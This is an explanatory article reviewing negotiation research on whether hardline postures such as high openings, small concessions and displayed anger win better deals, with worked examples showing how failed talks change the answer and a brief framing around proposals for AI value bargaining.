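# Do hardline postures win better deals? Evidence from negotiation research and diplomacy

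## What is a hardline posture, and what counts as a better deal?

A hardline posture is a way of bargaining that relies on high demands, small or rare concessions, threats, or a declared refusal to compromise. A softline bargainer asks for less at the start, concedes more readily and tries to keep the other side's goodwill. Unions, diplomats and people selling their homes have used both approaches, and researchers in psychology, economics and political science have long studied which one gets better terms.

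The question now also comes up about AI. Under some proposals for AI value bargaining, an AI system would settle terms between the differing values of the people it serves. People who expect such a system might also expect it to favor whoever demands the most, which would give them a reason to hold more extreme values, or at least to show them, well before any AI did any bargaining. Most of the relevant evidence comes from humans bargaining with other humans, and it is easy to misread without a few definitions.

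### One house sale

Suppose a woman is selling her house. If talks with the present buyer fail, she thinks she is equally likely to sell next month for $420,000 or $380,000. That prospect, worth $400,000 on average, is her outside option, meaning what she gets if there is no deal. (Much of the literature calls it a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".) If she doesn't mind the gamble, $400,000 is also her reservation value, the worst terms she would accept. In *BATNAs in Negotiation* (2016), James Sebenius of Harvard Business School likewise sets the minimum acceptable deal at the expected value of whatever would follow a "no". Because a "no" often leads to more talks with the same person, he separates a "tactical no", which turns down an offer in the hope of a better one, from a "final no".

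The buyer can get a comparable house for $440,000, so he will not pay more than that for this one. Any price in the bargaining zone, between $400,000 and $440,000, leaves both better off than no deal. At $415,000, the seller's surplus, her gain over her outside option, is $15,000, and the buyer's is $25,000. If they reach an impasse, meaning they part without agreement, they lose $40,000 of possible benefit between them. Some impasses are the right result, though. If the buyer's limit were $390,000, no price would suit both. *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023) points out that two parties whose limits do not overlap should prefer to walk away.

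So far the two are haggling over price alone, where each dollar she gains is a dollar he loses. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie called this distributive bargaining in their 1965 book on labor negotiations, which MIT Sloan has summarized. They distinguished it from integrative bargaining, where the parties trade across several issues so that both can gain. Mary Rowe's MIT course sheet, *More Terms in Negotiation*, gives examples from a house sale. The buyer may value the curtains and lawn furniture far more than the seller does, and the seller may badly want to stay until the school year ends, at little cost to the buyer. If the furnishings are worth $3,000 to him and $500 to her, and the delay is worth $6,000 to her and costs him $2,000, including both in the deal adds $6,500 to what they can share.

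### Four ways to keep score

The most obvious measure of a better deal is the price the parties agree on. By that measure, a seller who gets $425,000 has done better than one who gets $415,000.

A second measure, expected gain, also accounts for talks that fail. If p is the chance of agreement, P the price and R the value of the seller's outside option, she ends up on average with p × P + (1 − p) × R. She could have had R without negotiating, so her expected gain is p × (P − R), the chance of agreement times the surplus per deal. A hardline posture benefits her only if it makes this product higher than the softer alternative would.

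Say a moderate seller closes nine out of ten sales at $415,000, while a tough one holds out for $425,000 and loses more buyers. The table shows two versions of the tough seller.

| | Moderate | Tough, 60% agree | Tough, 50% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price when there is a deal | $425,000 less $10,000 = $415,000 | $425,000 | $425,000 |
| Surplus per deal | $15,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected gain | $13,500 | $15,000 | $12,500 |

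Toughness breaks even here at a 54% chance of agreement. The threshold is that low because a 2.4% higher price raises the seller's surplus by two-thirds, and her expected gain is her surplus multiplied by the chance of agreement. If her outside option falls to $300,000 and nothing else changes, the moderate seller's expected gain becomes $103,500, while the tough seller who closes 60% of her sales expects only $75,000. Toughness was worthwhile at those odds before, but it is now a bad mistake because she has much more to lose if the buyer leaves.

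Joint gain, the sum of both parties' surpluses, is a third measure. A seller who spends the whole negotiation defending a price may never find out about the curtains. Rowe grants that bargaining over fixed positions can bring one party more short-term profit, but warns that it may leave possible gains unrealized. A party can take a larger share of a smaller total and still come out ahead, so the same deal can look better on the first measure and worse on this one.

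A better deal can also mean a better relationship afterwards. If the seller stays on until June as the buyer's guest, it matters whether he feels cheated. Researchers usually measure this by asking about satisfaction, fairness and trust, but they do so much less often than they record prices. *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) pooled 34 studies of distributive bargaining and found 135 results on economic outcomes but only 30 on social and emotional ones. Hardline strategies did better on the economic outcomes, while softline strategies did better on the social and emotional ones.

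All four measures assume that the researcher knows what the parties want. Tsay and Bazerman (2009), in *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation*, stress that in the tradition they review, being rational means pursuing one's goals well, whatever those goals are. They cite an experiment in which people preferred a deal that gave each side $7 to one that gave them $8 and the other party $10. Someone with those preferences who chooses the first deal gets a dollar less than the second offered, but gets the outcome they prefer.

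### How dropping the failures flatters toughness

The tough seller in the earlier example closes half her sales. A researcher who compares only completed sales finds that she gets $425,000 and the moderate seller gets $415,000, and reports that toughness is worth $10,000. The result would be the same if toughness had caused 95% of her sales to fail. If the researcher counts each failed sale at the $400,000 outside option, the tough seller averages $412,500 and the moderate one $413,500, so the moderate seller does better by $1,000.

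Negotiation studies often leave failed talks out of their results. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, coded 1,015 studies and found that 585 did not mention impasses in their results and another 98 excluded them. Only 61 assigned a value to a failure. Of these, 19 used the outside option and 16 used zero, which can be far too low if the party had an alternative. They recommend reporting how many talks failed under each condition, then giving average outcomes both without the failures and with them, valuing each failure at the outside option or the reservation value where the instructions supplied one.

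Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (2025), make the same complaint about research on opening offers, and they think the habit may have inflated the apparent benefit of making the first offer and making it high. Of the 374 measured effects they collected, 320 concern the terms people agreed to or the counteroffers they made, 41 concern feelings afterwards, and only 13 concern whether there was a deal.

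Even a careful count of failed talks will miss failures that an experiment's design prevented. Schweinsberg and colleagues describe a study of American and Taiwanese negotiators in which 29% of talks collapsed. For a second round, the experimenters told participants that their goal was to negotiate an agreement worth as many points as possible, and added a few questions to answer afterwards. Only one of 87 negotiations then failed. Payment can have a similar effect. In nearly two-thirds of the results that Hüffmeier and colleagues pooled, participants earned their reward only if they reached agreement, which gave them an extra reason to put up with a tough bargainer.

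### Tactic, commitment, sincere value

"Hardline" also covers at least three different situations, which can sound identical across the table.

If the seller says she will never go below $430,000 but is privately willing to take $400,000, she is using a tactic. Her reservation value is still $400,000, so she can lower her price if the buyer starts to leave, though with some embarrassment. Mertes and colleagues list the usual tactics as threats, deception, high opening offers, and concessions that are small, rare or late.

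Or she may make it impossible for herself to back down. Suppose she signs a contract to pay her brother $50,000 if she sells for less than $430,000. Any price below that would now leave her worse off than no sale, so the bargaining zone shrinks to the top $10,000. This tactic is called a commitment, and its best-known theorist is the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls realizing in graduate school that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. The chapter *Commitment Tactics* quotes a passage from his 1960 book about union leaders who convince their members that management can pay $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less. The leaders then can't accept much less even if they want to, because they have lost control of the members or would lose their own jobs, and this makes their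 strike threat credible. But a commitment can also destroy a sale that both sides wanted, as the contract with the brother would if the buyer's true limit turned out to be $425,000.

The third seller grew up in the house and would rather keep it than sell it for less than $430,000. She isn't bluffing, and she hasn't bound herself or anyone else to that price. Her minimum is just more extreme from the buyer's point of view, and if talks end at $425,000, she loses nothing she wanted. Schweinsberg and colleagues make a related point about sacred values, which are values a person refuses to trade for money or other material goods. A negotiator may prefer no agreement to one that threatens their identity.

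The buyer has trouble telling these sellers apart, and the seller may not be sure which kind she is. Tsay and Bazerman review experiments in which people tended to adopt whatever idea of fairness favored their own side, and the stronger this bias was, the more likely they were to reach an impasse. When parties disagree about what is fair, each tends to assume the other is deliberately exaggerating, and may therefore treat a sincere demand as a bluff.

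The difference between showing an extreme value and having one is especially awkward for AI value bargaining. Suppose the first seller, to get a better price, talks herself into loving the house until $430,000 becomes her real limit, and then sells for $435,000. She gained $35,000 by her old values but only $5,000 by her new ones. If the buyer had stopped at $425,000, she would have refused, giving up a $25,000 gain by her old values and nothing by her new ones. Anyone who hardens their values to bargain better has to decide which set of values the deal is meant to serve. Researchers avoid this problem when they give each participant a table of points that defines what counts as winning.

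### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments provide the best evidence on cause and effect. Experimenters assign postures at random, so differences in results are unlikely to reflect other differences between tough and gentle people. They also set the reservation values, so they know the exact surplus. However, the settings are narrow. Of the 374 effects that Petrowsky and colleagues gathered, 366 came from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, and 357 came from one-time dealings with no later consequences for the participants. Bargaining zones in the exercises also tend to be wide. Schweinsberg and colleagues put the zones in some popular exercises at 72% to 100%, compared with roughly 5% for real car purchases, and a high demand is much safer when the zone is that wide.

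Surveys can show things that prices don't, such as whether anyone wanted the deal to fail. When Schweinsberg and colleagues asked people about their most recent negotiation that ended without an agreement, 17% said both sides had wanted the impasse, 39% said one side had forced it, and 44% said neither side had wanted it. These percentages are rough at best, because they rely on one side's memory of what both sides wanted.

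In statistical studies of real markets, real money is at stake and the data often include negotiations that failed. *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior* (Genesove and Mayer, 2001) examines Boston condominium owners in the 1990s who stood to sell for less than they had paid. An owner facing a $50,000 loss asked an estimated $12,500 to $17,500 more than other sellers would have, got $1,500 to $9,000 more, and was much less likely to sell at any given moment. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) finds a similar trade-off between price and the chance of a sale in millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at round multiples of $100, which signal a seller's willingness to accept less, drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell.

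The expected-gain rule gives a rough threshold for those online figures, assuming that a soft signal makes a sale 20% likelier and lowers final prices by the same 10% as offers. A seller then gains more on average from the soft signal if their outside option is worth less than about 40% of the normal price, and from the tougher listing if it is worth more. But researchers can rarely see a seller's outside option in such data, and sellers choose their own stance, so those who hold out may be the ones who can more easily wait.

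Case studies, mostly of diplomatic crises, come closest to the stakes people have in mind when they worry about values. Historians can learn from letters, minutes and memoirs what a leader demanded, what the other side believed and the order of events, none of which appear in sales records. But there are few such crises, and historians tend to study the dramatic ones. Nobody can observe the same crisis under a softer leader, so any claim about what toughness won depends on a judgment of what a milder stance would have won.

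## Do high demands, small concessions and anger win better terms?

In 1960 the psychologist Sidney Siegel and the economist Lawrence Fouraker published a theory that implies toughness should usually win better terms. They argued that people enter a negotiation with an aspiration level, the result they hope for, and revise it as they watch the other side. The buyer in the house sale, for example, hopes to pay $410,000. If the seller barely moves from her asking price, he decides that $410,000 was unrealistic, starts hoping for $425,000 and raises his offer. If she drops her price quickly, he may start hoping for $405,000. So when she makes a concession, she gives up money and also leads him to expect a lower price.

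Two years later the psychologist Charles Osgood gave nearly the opposite advice, with the nuclear arms race in mind. He thought rivals stay deadlocked because each is suspicious of the other's moves. He proposed that one side announce a small concession, make it without waiting for a promise in return, and go further if the other side answers in kind. Psychologists call this graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. Because the early steps are small, the side taking them loses little if the other doesn't respond.

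The two theories differ mainly in how they expect people to interpret a concession. Siegel and Fouraker expected people to see it as weakness they could exploit, while Osgood expected them to see it as good faith they should reciprocate.

### Testing the theories on iron ore and summer campers

MacMurray and Lawler (1986), in *Level-of-Aspiration Theory and Initial Stance in Bargaining*, had 84 people buy iron ore for an imaginary country. The buyers started at $5 a ton and the seller at $12. Each buyer believed the seller was a person in another room, but it was a fixed program. Over the first four rounds, the program came down by $1 for some buyers and by $3 for others. From the fifth round on, it matched whatever the buyer conceded. The bargaining could last up to 17 rounds.

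| | Tough start | Soft start |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's concessions, first four rounds | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Buyer's concessions, first four rounds | $1.11 | $1.76 |
| Positions after round four | $11.00 and $6.11 | $9.00 and $6.76 |
| Halfway between them | $8.56 | $7.88 |
| Buyer's concessions, whole negotiation | $2.99 | $2.48 |

Early on, buyers conceded more to the seller who conceded more, which supported Osgood's view. But by the end, buyers who had faced the tough start had conceded about 50 cents a ton more in total, which supported Siegel and Fouraker's.

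But a tough start could have helped the seller without changing the buyers' hopes. The seller conceded $2 less after starting tough, while the buyer conceded only 65 cents less. Once the program began matching the buyer's concessions, a deal was likely to land near the halfway point between their offers, which was already almost 70 cents higher after the tough start. Much of the seller's advantage may have come from having conceded less by then.

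The buyers' impressions of the seller give the aspiration theory more direct support. Buyers who rated the seller as firm tended to concede more over the whole negotiation, while finding the seller reasonable made almost no difference. But the buyers had little reason to walk out, because they were promised $1 if they failed to agree, the same as they would earn at the worst possible price.

The order of the seller's concessions also mattered, but only briefly. Some buyers saw the seller concede most at the start and then stop, some saw equal concessions, and some saw none followed by a large one. Buyers in the first group conceded $1.71 in the early rounds, compared with $1.30 in the other two, but MacMurray and Lawler found no reliable difference by the end.

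An older experiment, *Determinants of bargaining behavior in a bilateral monopoly situation* (Druckman, Zechmeister and Solomon, 1972), found a clearer case of exploitation. Boys at a summer camp bought from a simulated seller. They grew tougher when the seller softened over time, and conceded at a steady rate when the seller did. The size of the first concession had no significant effect. The boys seem to have responded to the trend, since a seller who gives more each round gives the buyer a good reason to wait.

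MacMurray and Lawler's review of the earlier experiments found the best support for Siegel and Fouraker's view that toughness works in studies of opening offers. Several researchers found that simulated bargainers who stayed tough throughout got few concessions and sometimes no deal. In 1973 Samuel Komorita similarly reported that toughness worked in the early and middle stages, but that concessions worked better after a long deadlock in which the parties expected heavy losses.

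This evidence supports starting firm and softening later, but at the summer camp, the boys held out when the seller softened. Deadlock may explain the difference, because a concession after a long standoff looks like an attempt to rescue the deal, while one that follows smaller concessions leads the other side to expect more.

A more recent experiment supports the idea that how people read a concession depends on context. Griessmair and Druckman (2017), in *To Match or Not to Match?*, had 107 graduate students sell tablet computers online to a buyer they believed was a student elsewhere. All of them received the same offers. At first the buyer conceded a little on one issue at a time. In the fourth counteroffer, the buyer addressed all three issues at once, conceding a lot on price, which mattered most to the sellers, and asking for something in return on the length of the license contract,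 which mattered least to them.

Only the buyer's messages varied. Sellers were more likely to reciprocate the new offer if the buyer's earlier messages had treated the negotiation as a shared problem than if they had argued the buyer's own case. Sellers were also more likely to reciprocate if the buyer explained what the offer was for. A hardliner who finally makes a generous offer may therefore get less for it than a friendlier bargainer would, because the other side has learned to suspect a trick.

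Negotiators' own goals matter, as well as the expectations they create in others. Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner (2020), in *Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations*, pooled experiments on goals and found that people with more difficult goals got better individual outcomes, whether or not the negotiation offered room for trades. Making the goal more specific had no detectable effect. A seller aiming for $430,000 will probably open higher and give way later than one who would be happy with $415,000, so some of what looks like skill with tough tactics could be the effect of a higher goal.

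### When hardliners did best

The meta-analysis by Hüffmeier and colleagues found better economic terms for hardliners and better feelings for softliners. It covered more than 7,000 people, according to *Negotiation strategies*, a reposted press release from Leuphana University. The large sample also let the researchers examine when each approach works best, using predictions based on the theories of Siegel, Fouraker and Osgood.

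Hüffmeier and colleagues found that hardliners gained most when the parties could see each other, when the other party was male, when negotiators had instructions to maximize their own outcome, and when they knew the bargaining zone.

Knowing the zone helps because a seller who knows the buyer will pay up to $440,000 can hold out for $435,000 with some confidence, while one who is guessing may hold out for a price the buyer would never pay. Experimenters can give participants this information, but real sellers rarely have it. Negotiators who have no idea of the other side's limit should probably expect toughness to gain them less than the overall average.

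The benefit of visual contact is harder to explain. In the press release, Hüffmeier suggests that people can signal dominance more easily across a table than by telephone or internet. But an earlier meta-analysis by Allen and colleagues, which Griessmair and Druckman discuss, found an advantage for hardline bargaining in settings without communication. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because seeing someone is different from being able to talk to them, but they leave it unclear whether a hardliner should prefer to meet in person.

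The gender result has a rough parallel in the iron-ore experiment, where men conceded more than women to both soft and tough sellers. That experiment therefore gives no sign that toughness in particular works better on men. Comparisons across experiments are also weaker evidence than the experiments themselves. Researchers who let participants see each other may also have used different tasks, rewards or time limits, and any of these could have produced the difference.

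Softliners got their best economic results when they closely matched the other side's concessions. This part of Osgood's advice lets a negotiator be friendly without being exploited, because a buyer who makes no concessions receives none. It is debatable whether this approach is soft, since it is as unyielding as any hardline posture when the opponent refuses to move.

Hüffmeier and colleagues wrongly predicted that softliners would come out ahead when an impasse was likely and would mean large losses. Their result seems to conflict with the case of the house seller whose outside option fell to $300,000 and who lost heavily by staying tough, but in that case only she had more to lose. If both sides would lose a lot from failure, the person facing a tough demand also has a stronger reason to accept it. The rewards in these experiments mostly depended on reaching agreement, which may have added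 to the pressure to accept.

### The price of a high opening offer

Opening offers have attracted far more research than any other hardline tactic. A 2025 meta-analysis by Petrowsky and colleagues covers 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It reports results as Hedges' g, which puts prices, points and satisfaction scores on a common scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups (the pooled standard deviation), with a small correction for small samples.

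Suppose sellers who open moderately average $415,000, with a standard deviation of $8,000. If those who open ambitiously average $419,000, g is 0.5, and if they average $423,000, g is 1. A positive g for prices means the person who made the offer did better, while a negative g for deals or feelings means fewer agreements or an unhappier recipient.

| What the researchers compared | Effects | Average g | Range covering 80% of true effects | Corrected for publication bias |
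|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price: moving first or second | 80 | 0.42 | −0.32 to 1.16 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Price: ambitious or moderate opening | 187 | 1.14 | −0.12 to 2.40 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Price: correlation with size of opening | 53 | 1.56 | 0.29 to 2.83 | 0.82 to 1.44 |
| Agreements: mainly ambitious or moderate opening | 13 | −0.42 | −0.83 to −0.01 | No bias detected |
| Recipient's feelings: mainly ambitious or moderate opening | 41 | −0.40 | −0.64 to −0.17 | −0.34 |

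The comparison between ambitious and moderate openings is the most useful for judging toughness because experimenters chose the offers. The correlation is larger, but people who choose to open high may also have higher goals or better alternatives. In the house example, a g of 1.14 would add about $9,100 to the price. If prices follow a bell curve, the average ambitious opener would do better than about 87% of moderate openers.

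Petrowsky and colleagues found that the effect grew with the gap between the two opening offers, with g rising by about 0.045 for each additional 1%. At that rate, an opening 10% above the moderate one would produce a g of 0.45, and reaching the average of 1.14 would take a difference of roughly 25%. These figures are based on the range of offers experimenters chose, and the same gains may not continue for demands beyond that range.

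The corrected figures in the last column adjust for publication bias. Researchers find it easier to publish a striking result than a null one, so published studies taken together tend to exaggerate effects. Petrowsky and colleagues applied seven statistical methods for detecting this bias. Of the 21 checks they ran on prices, 14 suggested bias, compared with one of 14 on agreements and feelings.

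The methods differ in how much they subtract for bias. For ambitious openings, some found no bias, while the two that lowered the estimate put g at 0.56 and 0.32. At 0.56, the average ambitious opener would still beat about 71% of moderate ones, but the uncertainty interval around 0.56 just includes zero. The advantage of simply moving first is even less certain and might be zero. An ambitious opening probably raises the price, but by much less than the headline figure implies.

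The drawbacks barely shrink after correction. By a standard conversion, a g of −0.42 roughly doubles the odds of an impasse, which could mean that 19% of talks fail instead of 10%. However, that estimate rests on just seven studies, all of negotiations over a single issue. A check for missing studies has limited ability to detect bias in so small a sample, so finding none is only mildly reassuring.

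The research relied on one-off exercises, and 77 of the 90 studies used Western samples. Only six studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded what they would test before collecting the data.

### More issues, smaller effects

A high opening offer seems to have less effect when the parties are negotiating more than price. Across all the price measures, Petrowsky and colleagues found an average g of 1.17 for negotiations over one issue, 0.35 for two and 0.71 for three or more. The average doesn't fall steadily as issues are added, and only 11 effects come from two-issue negotiations. When ambitious openings were compared directly with moderate ones, the average was 1.19 for one issue and 0.68 for three or more, but the 0.68 comes from three studies and the difference could be due to chance.

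There is good reason to expect some decline, though, because an opening offer on several issues gives away information. If the house seller begins by asking for $435,000 and permission to stay until June, the buyer learns that June matters to her. The delay would cost him only $2,000, but he can complain that it would ruin his plans and ask for $5,000 off the price. Even so, Petrowsky and colleagues found that opening offers in more complex negotiations still favored the person making them on average, although moving first backfired in some well-known experiments.

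They then ran two preregistered experiments with 2,121 American participants recruited online. In one, 1,052 people tried to buy a pharmaceutical plant and were told to pay no more than $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. In the other, 1,069 people negotiated over several issues in the sale of a café. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers in both experiments, but the effect was smaller for the café. The opening demand accounted for about 32% of the variation in buyers' final counteroffers for the plant and 18% for the café.

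Those counteroffers are an imperfect substitute for prices, because the seller was a script that rejected every counteroffer below its opening demand, and the talks ended after the fourth. Three of the four opening demands for the plant were above the most a buyer was supposed to pay, so no sensible buyer could have closed those deals. The experiment shows that higher demands draw higher counteroffers, but not how much of that increase would remain in the final price if a real seller had to come down to reach a deal.

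Buyers who faced higher demands also thought an impasse was more likely and had a lower opinion of the relationship. The effect on counteroffers was significantly weaker for the café, but these two effects were not. If that holds more widely, a high opening demand would gain less in a complicated negotiation than in a simple one and cause nearly as much ill will.

### Why a high number pulls people toward it

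The standard explanation for the power of opening offers is anchoring, the tendency for the first number people hear to influence their later estimates, even when that number is irrelevant. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, recount the classic demonstration by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune rigged to land on either 10 or 65, then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

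Initial numbers also influence professionals' estimates. Two researchers asked one group of auditors whether management fraud occurred in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies, and asked another group whether it occurred in more than 200. The first group then estimated 16.5 cases per 1,000, and the second estimated 43.1. Orr and Guthrie also describe experiments in which mock jurors' awards depended on how much the plaintiff's lawyer had requested.

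Psychologists have several explanations for this. One is that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. Another is that people test whether the anchor could be right, which brings supporting facts to mind. A buyer who hears that a townhouse costs $750,000 notices the spacious backyard and the oak floors. A third is that any number a person has in mind affects whatever they estimate next, but this can't fully explain the effect. When researchers asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than 150 meters, the number affected their later guesses about its height much more than their guesses about its width.

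Negotiators can have good reason to let an opening offer influence them. A house's list price, for example, usually contains some information about what the house is worth. But people can rely on an opening offer too much. Orr and Guthrie expected knowledge and experience to protect negotiators from this, but found only partial evidence that either does.

But anchoring may not explain what happened in the pharmaceutical sale. Petrowsky and colleagues asked the buyers afterwards what the opening offer had made them think and feel. Buyers who faced higher demands reported thinking less about the plant's good points and feeling less reluctant to move away from the seller's number. The usual accounts of anchoring predict the opposite of both results. People may have poor insight into such processes, but the researchers point out that poor insight should have produced no pattern rather than a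 reversed one.

One reaction did run in the expected direction. Buyers who faced higher demands saw the seller as more powerful, and buyers who saw the seller as more powerful offered more. In the sale of the plant, perceived power accounted for 44% of the variation in final counteroffers that the measured reactions explained, compared with only 12% in the sale of the café. This is close to Siegel and Fouraker's original idea that the buyer takes a high demand as a sign of the seller's strength and lowers his hopes.

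The two explanations have different implications for hardliners. If a high demand works mainly through anchoring, it should have some effect even on a buyer who knows the number is absurd, but if it works by suggesting that the seller has other options, it should have much less effect on a buyer who knows the seller has none. The questionnaire can't show which explanation is right, because the buyers answered it after bargaining and may have been rationalizing what they had already done. They also reported a good deal of anger at high demands, and Mertes and colleagues found that small concessions provoke anger too.

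### When the hardliner is the angry one

Negotiators also use anger to get concessions. Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues pooled 64 published and unpublished studies in *The Effects of Emotional Expressions in Negotiation* (2020) and found that showing negative emotions generally led the other side to concede more. They say this "presumably" lets the angry party claim more value, but a concession during talks does not guarantee a better final deal. Showing negative emotions also reduced trust and left the other side less satisfied.

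In a 2004 experiment by Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead, participants negotiated by computer with an opponent whose messages expressed anger, happiness or no emotion. Participants conceded more to the angry opponent than to the happy one. They took the anger as a sign of the opponent's limit and adjusted their demands to fit. The effect disappeared when the opponent made large concessions, which fits this explanation because someone who keeps conceding clearly hasn't reached their limit.

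Anger can therefore have some of the same effect as refusing to concede. If the seller loses her temper at an offer of $412,000, the buyer may conclude that her reservation value is not far below that, even though it is really $400,000. Sharma and colleagues found that such inferences helped explain the concessions, along with the impression that the angry person was tough and the feelings the anger provoked in the recipient.

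The size of the effect varied with the parties' power, their culture, how people managed the emotions they showed, and the stage of the negotiation. Power probably matters because weaker parties have more reason to work out what an angry person will accept. A buyer who can get an equally good house at the same price can just leave. Culture can reverse the effect. In 2010 Hajo Adam, Aiwa Shirako and William Maddux reported that European American negotiators made larger concessions to an opponent who expressed anger than to one who didn't, while Asian and Asian American negotiators made smaller ones.

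Fake anger can also backfire. In experiments published in 2013, Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and van Kleef compared two ways of putting on anger. In "surface acting", a person looks angry without feeling it. In "deep acting", the person first works up the feeling, for instance by dwelling on something infuriating. Opponents of the surface actors made higher demands than opponents of people who showed no emotion, and the researchers traced this to a loss of trust. Deep acting lowered opponents' demands because it made the person seem tough.

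So showing anger works best for negotiators who have made themselves feel it, but they must then make decisions while angry. The house seller might get the buyer to raise his $412,000 offer by becoming truly furious, but she would still be furious when deciding whether to accept $418,000.

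## How often does toughness lose the deal, and when is the risk worth it?

Until recently, researchers had only three small experiments on how small or late concessions affect the risk of impasse, with 16 to 24 people in each group. Two found that a bargainer who conceded less, or later, caused more impasses, and the third found no clear difference. In all three, the parties exchanged only numbers. Mertes and colleagues therefore ran a larger, more realistic experiment designed to study failed talks.

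### Six rounds over a factory

In one study, 173 people in Germany, mostly students, played the buyer of a pharmaceutical factory in a negotiation by online chat. Building a new factory would cost the buyer €30 million, and the seller had another offer of €12 million, so any price between the two was better for both sides than no deal. Participants read that the buyer had already offered €11 million and the seller had asked for €31 million.

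Each buyer believed the seller was another participant, but it was the experimenter, pasting replies from a script. The seller argued politely for the factory's merits and answered each concession with one that was either equal in size or, when playing tough, a quarter as large. Each reply stated both amounts. If a buyer raised their offer by €4 million, the tough seller mentioned that increase and then lowered the price by €1 million. After six rounds, the buyer could accept the seller's last price or leave. The seller never walked out, so every impasse was the buyer's choice.

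| Seller's response to the buyer's concessions | Buyers | Impasses | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched in full throughout | 43 | 6 | 14.0% |
| Returned a quarter throughout | 44 | 30 | 68.2% |
| Returned a quarter for three rounds, then matched in full | 43 | 14 | 32.6% |
| Matched in full for three rounds, then returned a quarter | 43 | 13 | 30.2% |

Consistent toughness multiplied the odds of an impasse by about 13, while high opening offers only about doubled them in the meta-analysis by Petrowsky and colleagues. A negotiator who opens high can still come down later, but the consistently tough seller barely did.

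### Why buyers turned down good prices

Every buyer had received an offer below €30 million by the second round. All 63 who left without a deal had therefore at some point refused a price better than their alternative.

A seller who returns a quarter of each concession might drive buyers away for two reasons. The buyer gets a worse price, and the seller breaks the norm of reciprocity, the expectation that people will repay what others give them. Mertes and colleagues used the mixed patterns to separate these explanations. The seller who started tough conceded about €6.6 million in total, similar to the €7.3 million conceded by the seller who started generously. Buyers rated the seller who started tough as clearly more competitive (5.8 versus 4.9 on a seven-point scale), but they walked out on both sellers at almost the same rate. The researchers concluded that lost value caused the failures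 much more than broken reciprocity did.

Value could matter so much even when every offer was profitable because it is much easier to reject a small gain on principle than a large one. A buyer who conceded €8 million in all would get a final price of €23 million from the fully matching seller and €29 million from the consistently tough one. Compared with building a factory, the first price saves €7 million and the second only €1 million.

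The evidence against reciprocity is weaker than the evidence for value. With 43 buyers in each mixed group, the true difference in impasse rates could be as large as about 20 percentage points in either direction. The researchers also asked buyers how competitive the seller was, but not whether the seller had broken a norm. Because every euro the seller kept was a euro the buyer lost, the researchers could not tell whether buyers disliked the bad price or getting the smaller share.

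After every second round of the talks, buyers rated their anger and how much they agreed with statements such as "My counterpart wanted the negotiation to fail." Under consistent toughness, their average suspicion that the seller did not want a deal rose from 3.8 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, while under full matching it fell from 2.4 to 2.0. Anger rose from 2.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale under consistent toughness and stayed below 1.8 under full matching.

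Anger and suspicion each seemed to explain part of the effect of toughness when the researchers analyzed them separately. Neither had a clear effect of its own in a combined analysis, perhaps because angry buyers were usually suspicious too. The experimenters also didn't control either feeling directly, so these results are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that a buyer who thinks the seller is wasting their time sees little point in continuing.

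### Where toughness breaks even

The impasse rates let us estimate whether the tough seller's higher price was worth the risk. The opening offers are €20 million apart. If the seller matches every concession, each side moves €10 million and they meet at €21 million. If the seller concedes only a quarter as much as the buyer, the buyer moves €16 million, the seller moves €4 million, and they meet at €27 million.

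When a seller starts tough and then matches the buyer's concessions, the price depends on when the buyer concedes. Buyers facing this kind of seller conceded about as much in the first three rounds as in the last three, so the two sides would meet at around €23.3 million.

| | Full matching | A quarter throughout | A quarter, then full matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price where the offers meet | €21 million | €27 million | €23.3 million |
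| Seller's surplus over the €12 million offer | €9 million | €15 million | €11.3 million |
| Agreement rate | 86.0% | 31.8% | 67.4% |
| Seller's expected gain | €7.7 million | €4.8 million | €7.6 million |
| Buyer's expected gain | €7.7 million | €1.0 million | €4.5 million |

The consistently tough seller gets two-thirds more from each deal than the matching seller, but she closes so few that she does much worse on average. To do as well, she would need to reach agreement about 52% of the time (€7.7 million divided by €15 million). The seller who starts tough and then softens does roughly as well as the matching seller, but the buyer does much worse.

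This calculation is illustrative because it uses the experiment's agreement rates but not its prices. It assumes that every successful negotiation continues until the offers meet. Buyers could instead accept the seller's current price before then, which would help both kinds of seller, but the matching one proportionally more. If every successful buyer conceded €8 million and then accepted, the break-even rate would rise to about 56%. The calculation also assumes that the €12 million offer stays open, that the seller cares only about the average result, and that money is all that matters to either side, which is not true when someone holds an issue sacred.

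The most important question is whether the tough seller's 68% failure rate is realistic. Mertes and colleagues paid every participant €15 regardless of the result, which removed the usual pressure to agree and let annoyed buyers reject a profitable price without losing money. If putting real money at stake cut the tough seller's failure rate below about 48% and left the other seller's at 14%, the tough seller would earn more on average.

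Some evidence suggests that flat pay didn't make people careless about reaching a deal. In a pretest that paired real participants without a script, four of 20 pairs failed to agree. In *Concession Bargaining*, 288 people divided points worth real money, and 7% to 25% of their negotiations failed, depending on the rules. Bargainers with up to five attempts to agree conceded less and failed more often than those with only three. But none of these people faced a scripted hardliner, so the comparison can't show how a buyer with money at stake would have reacted to one.

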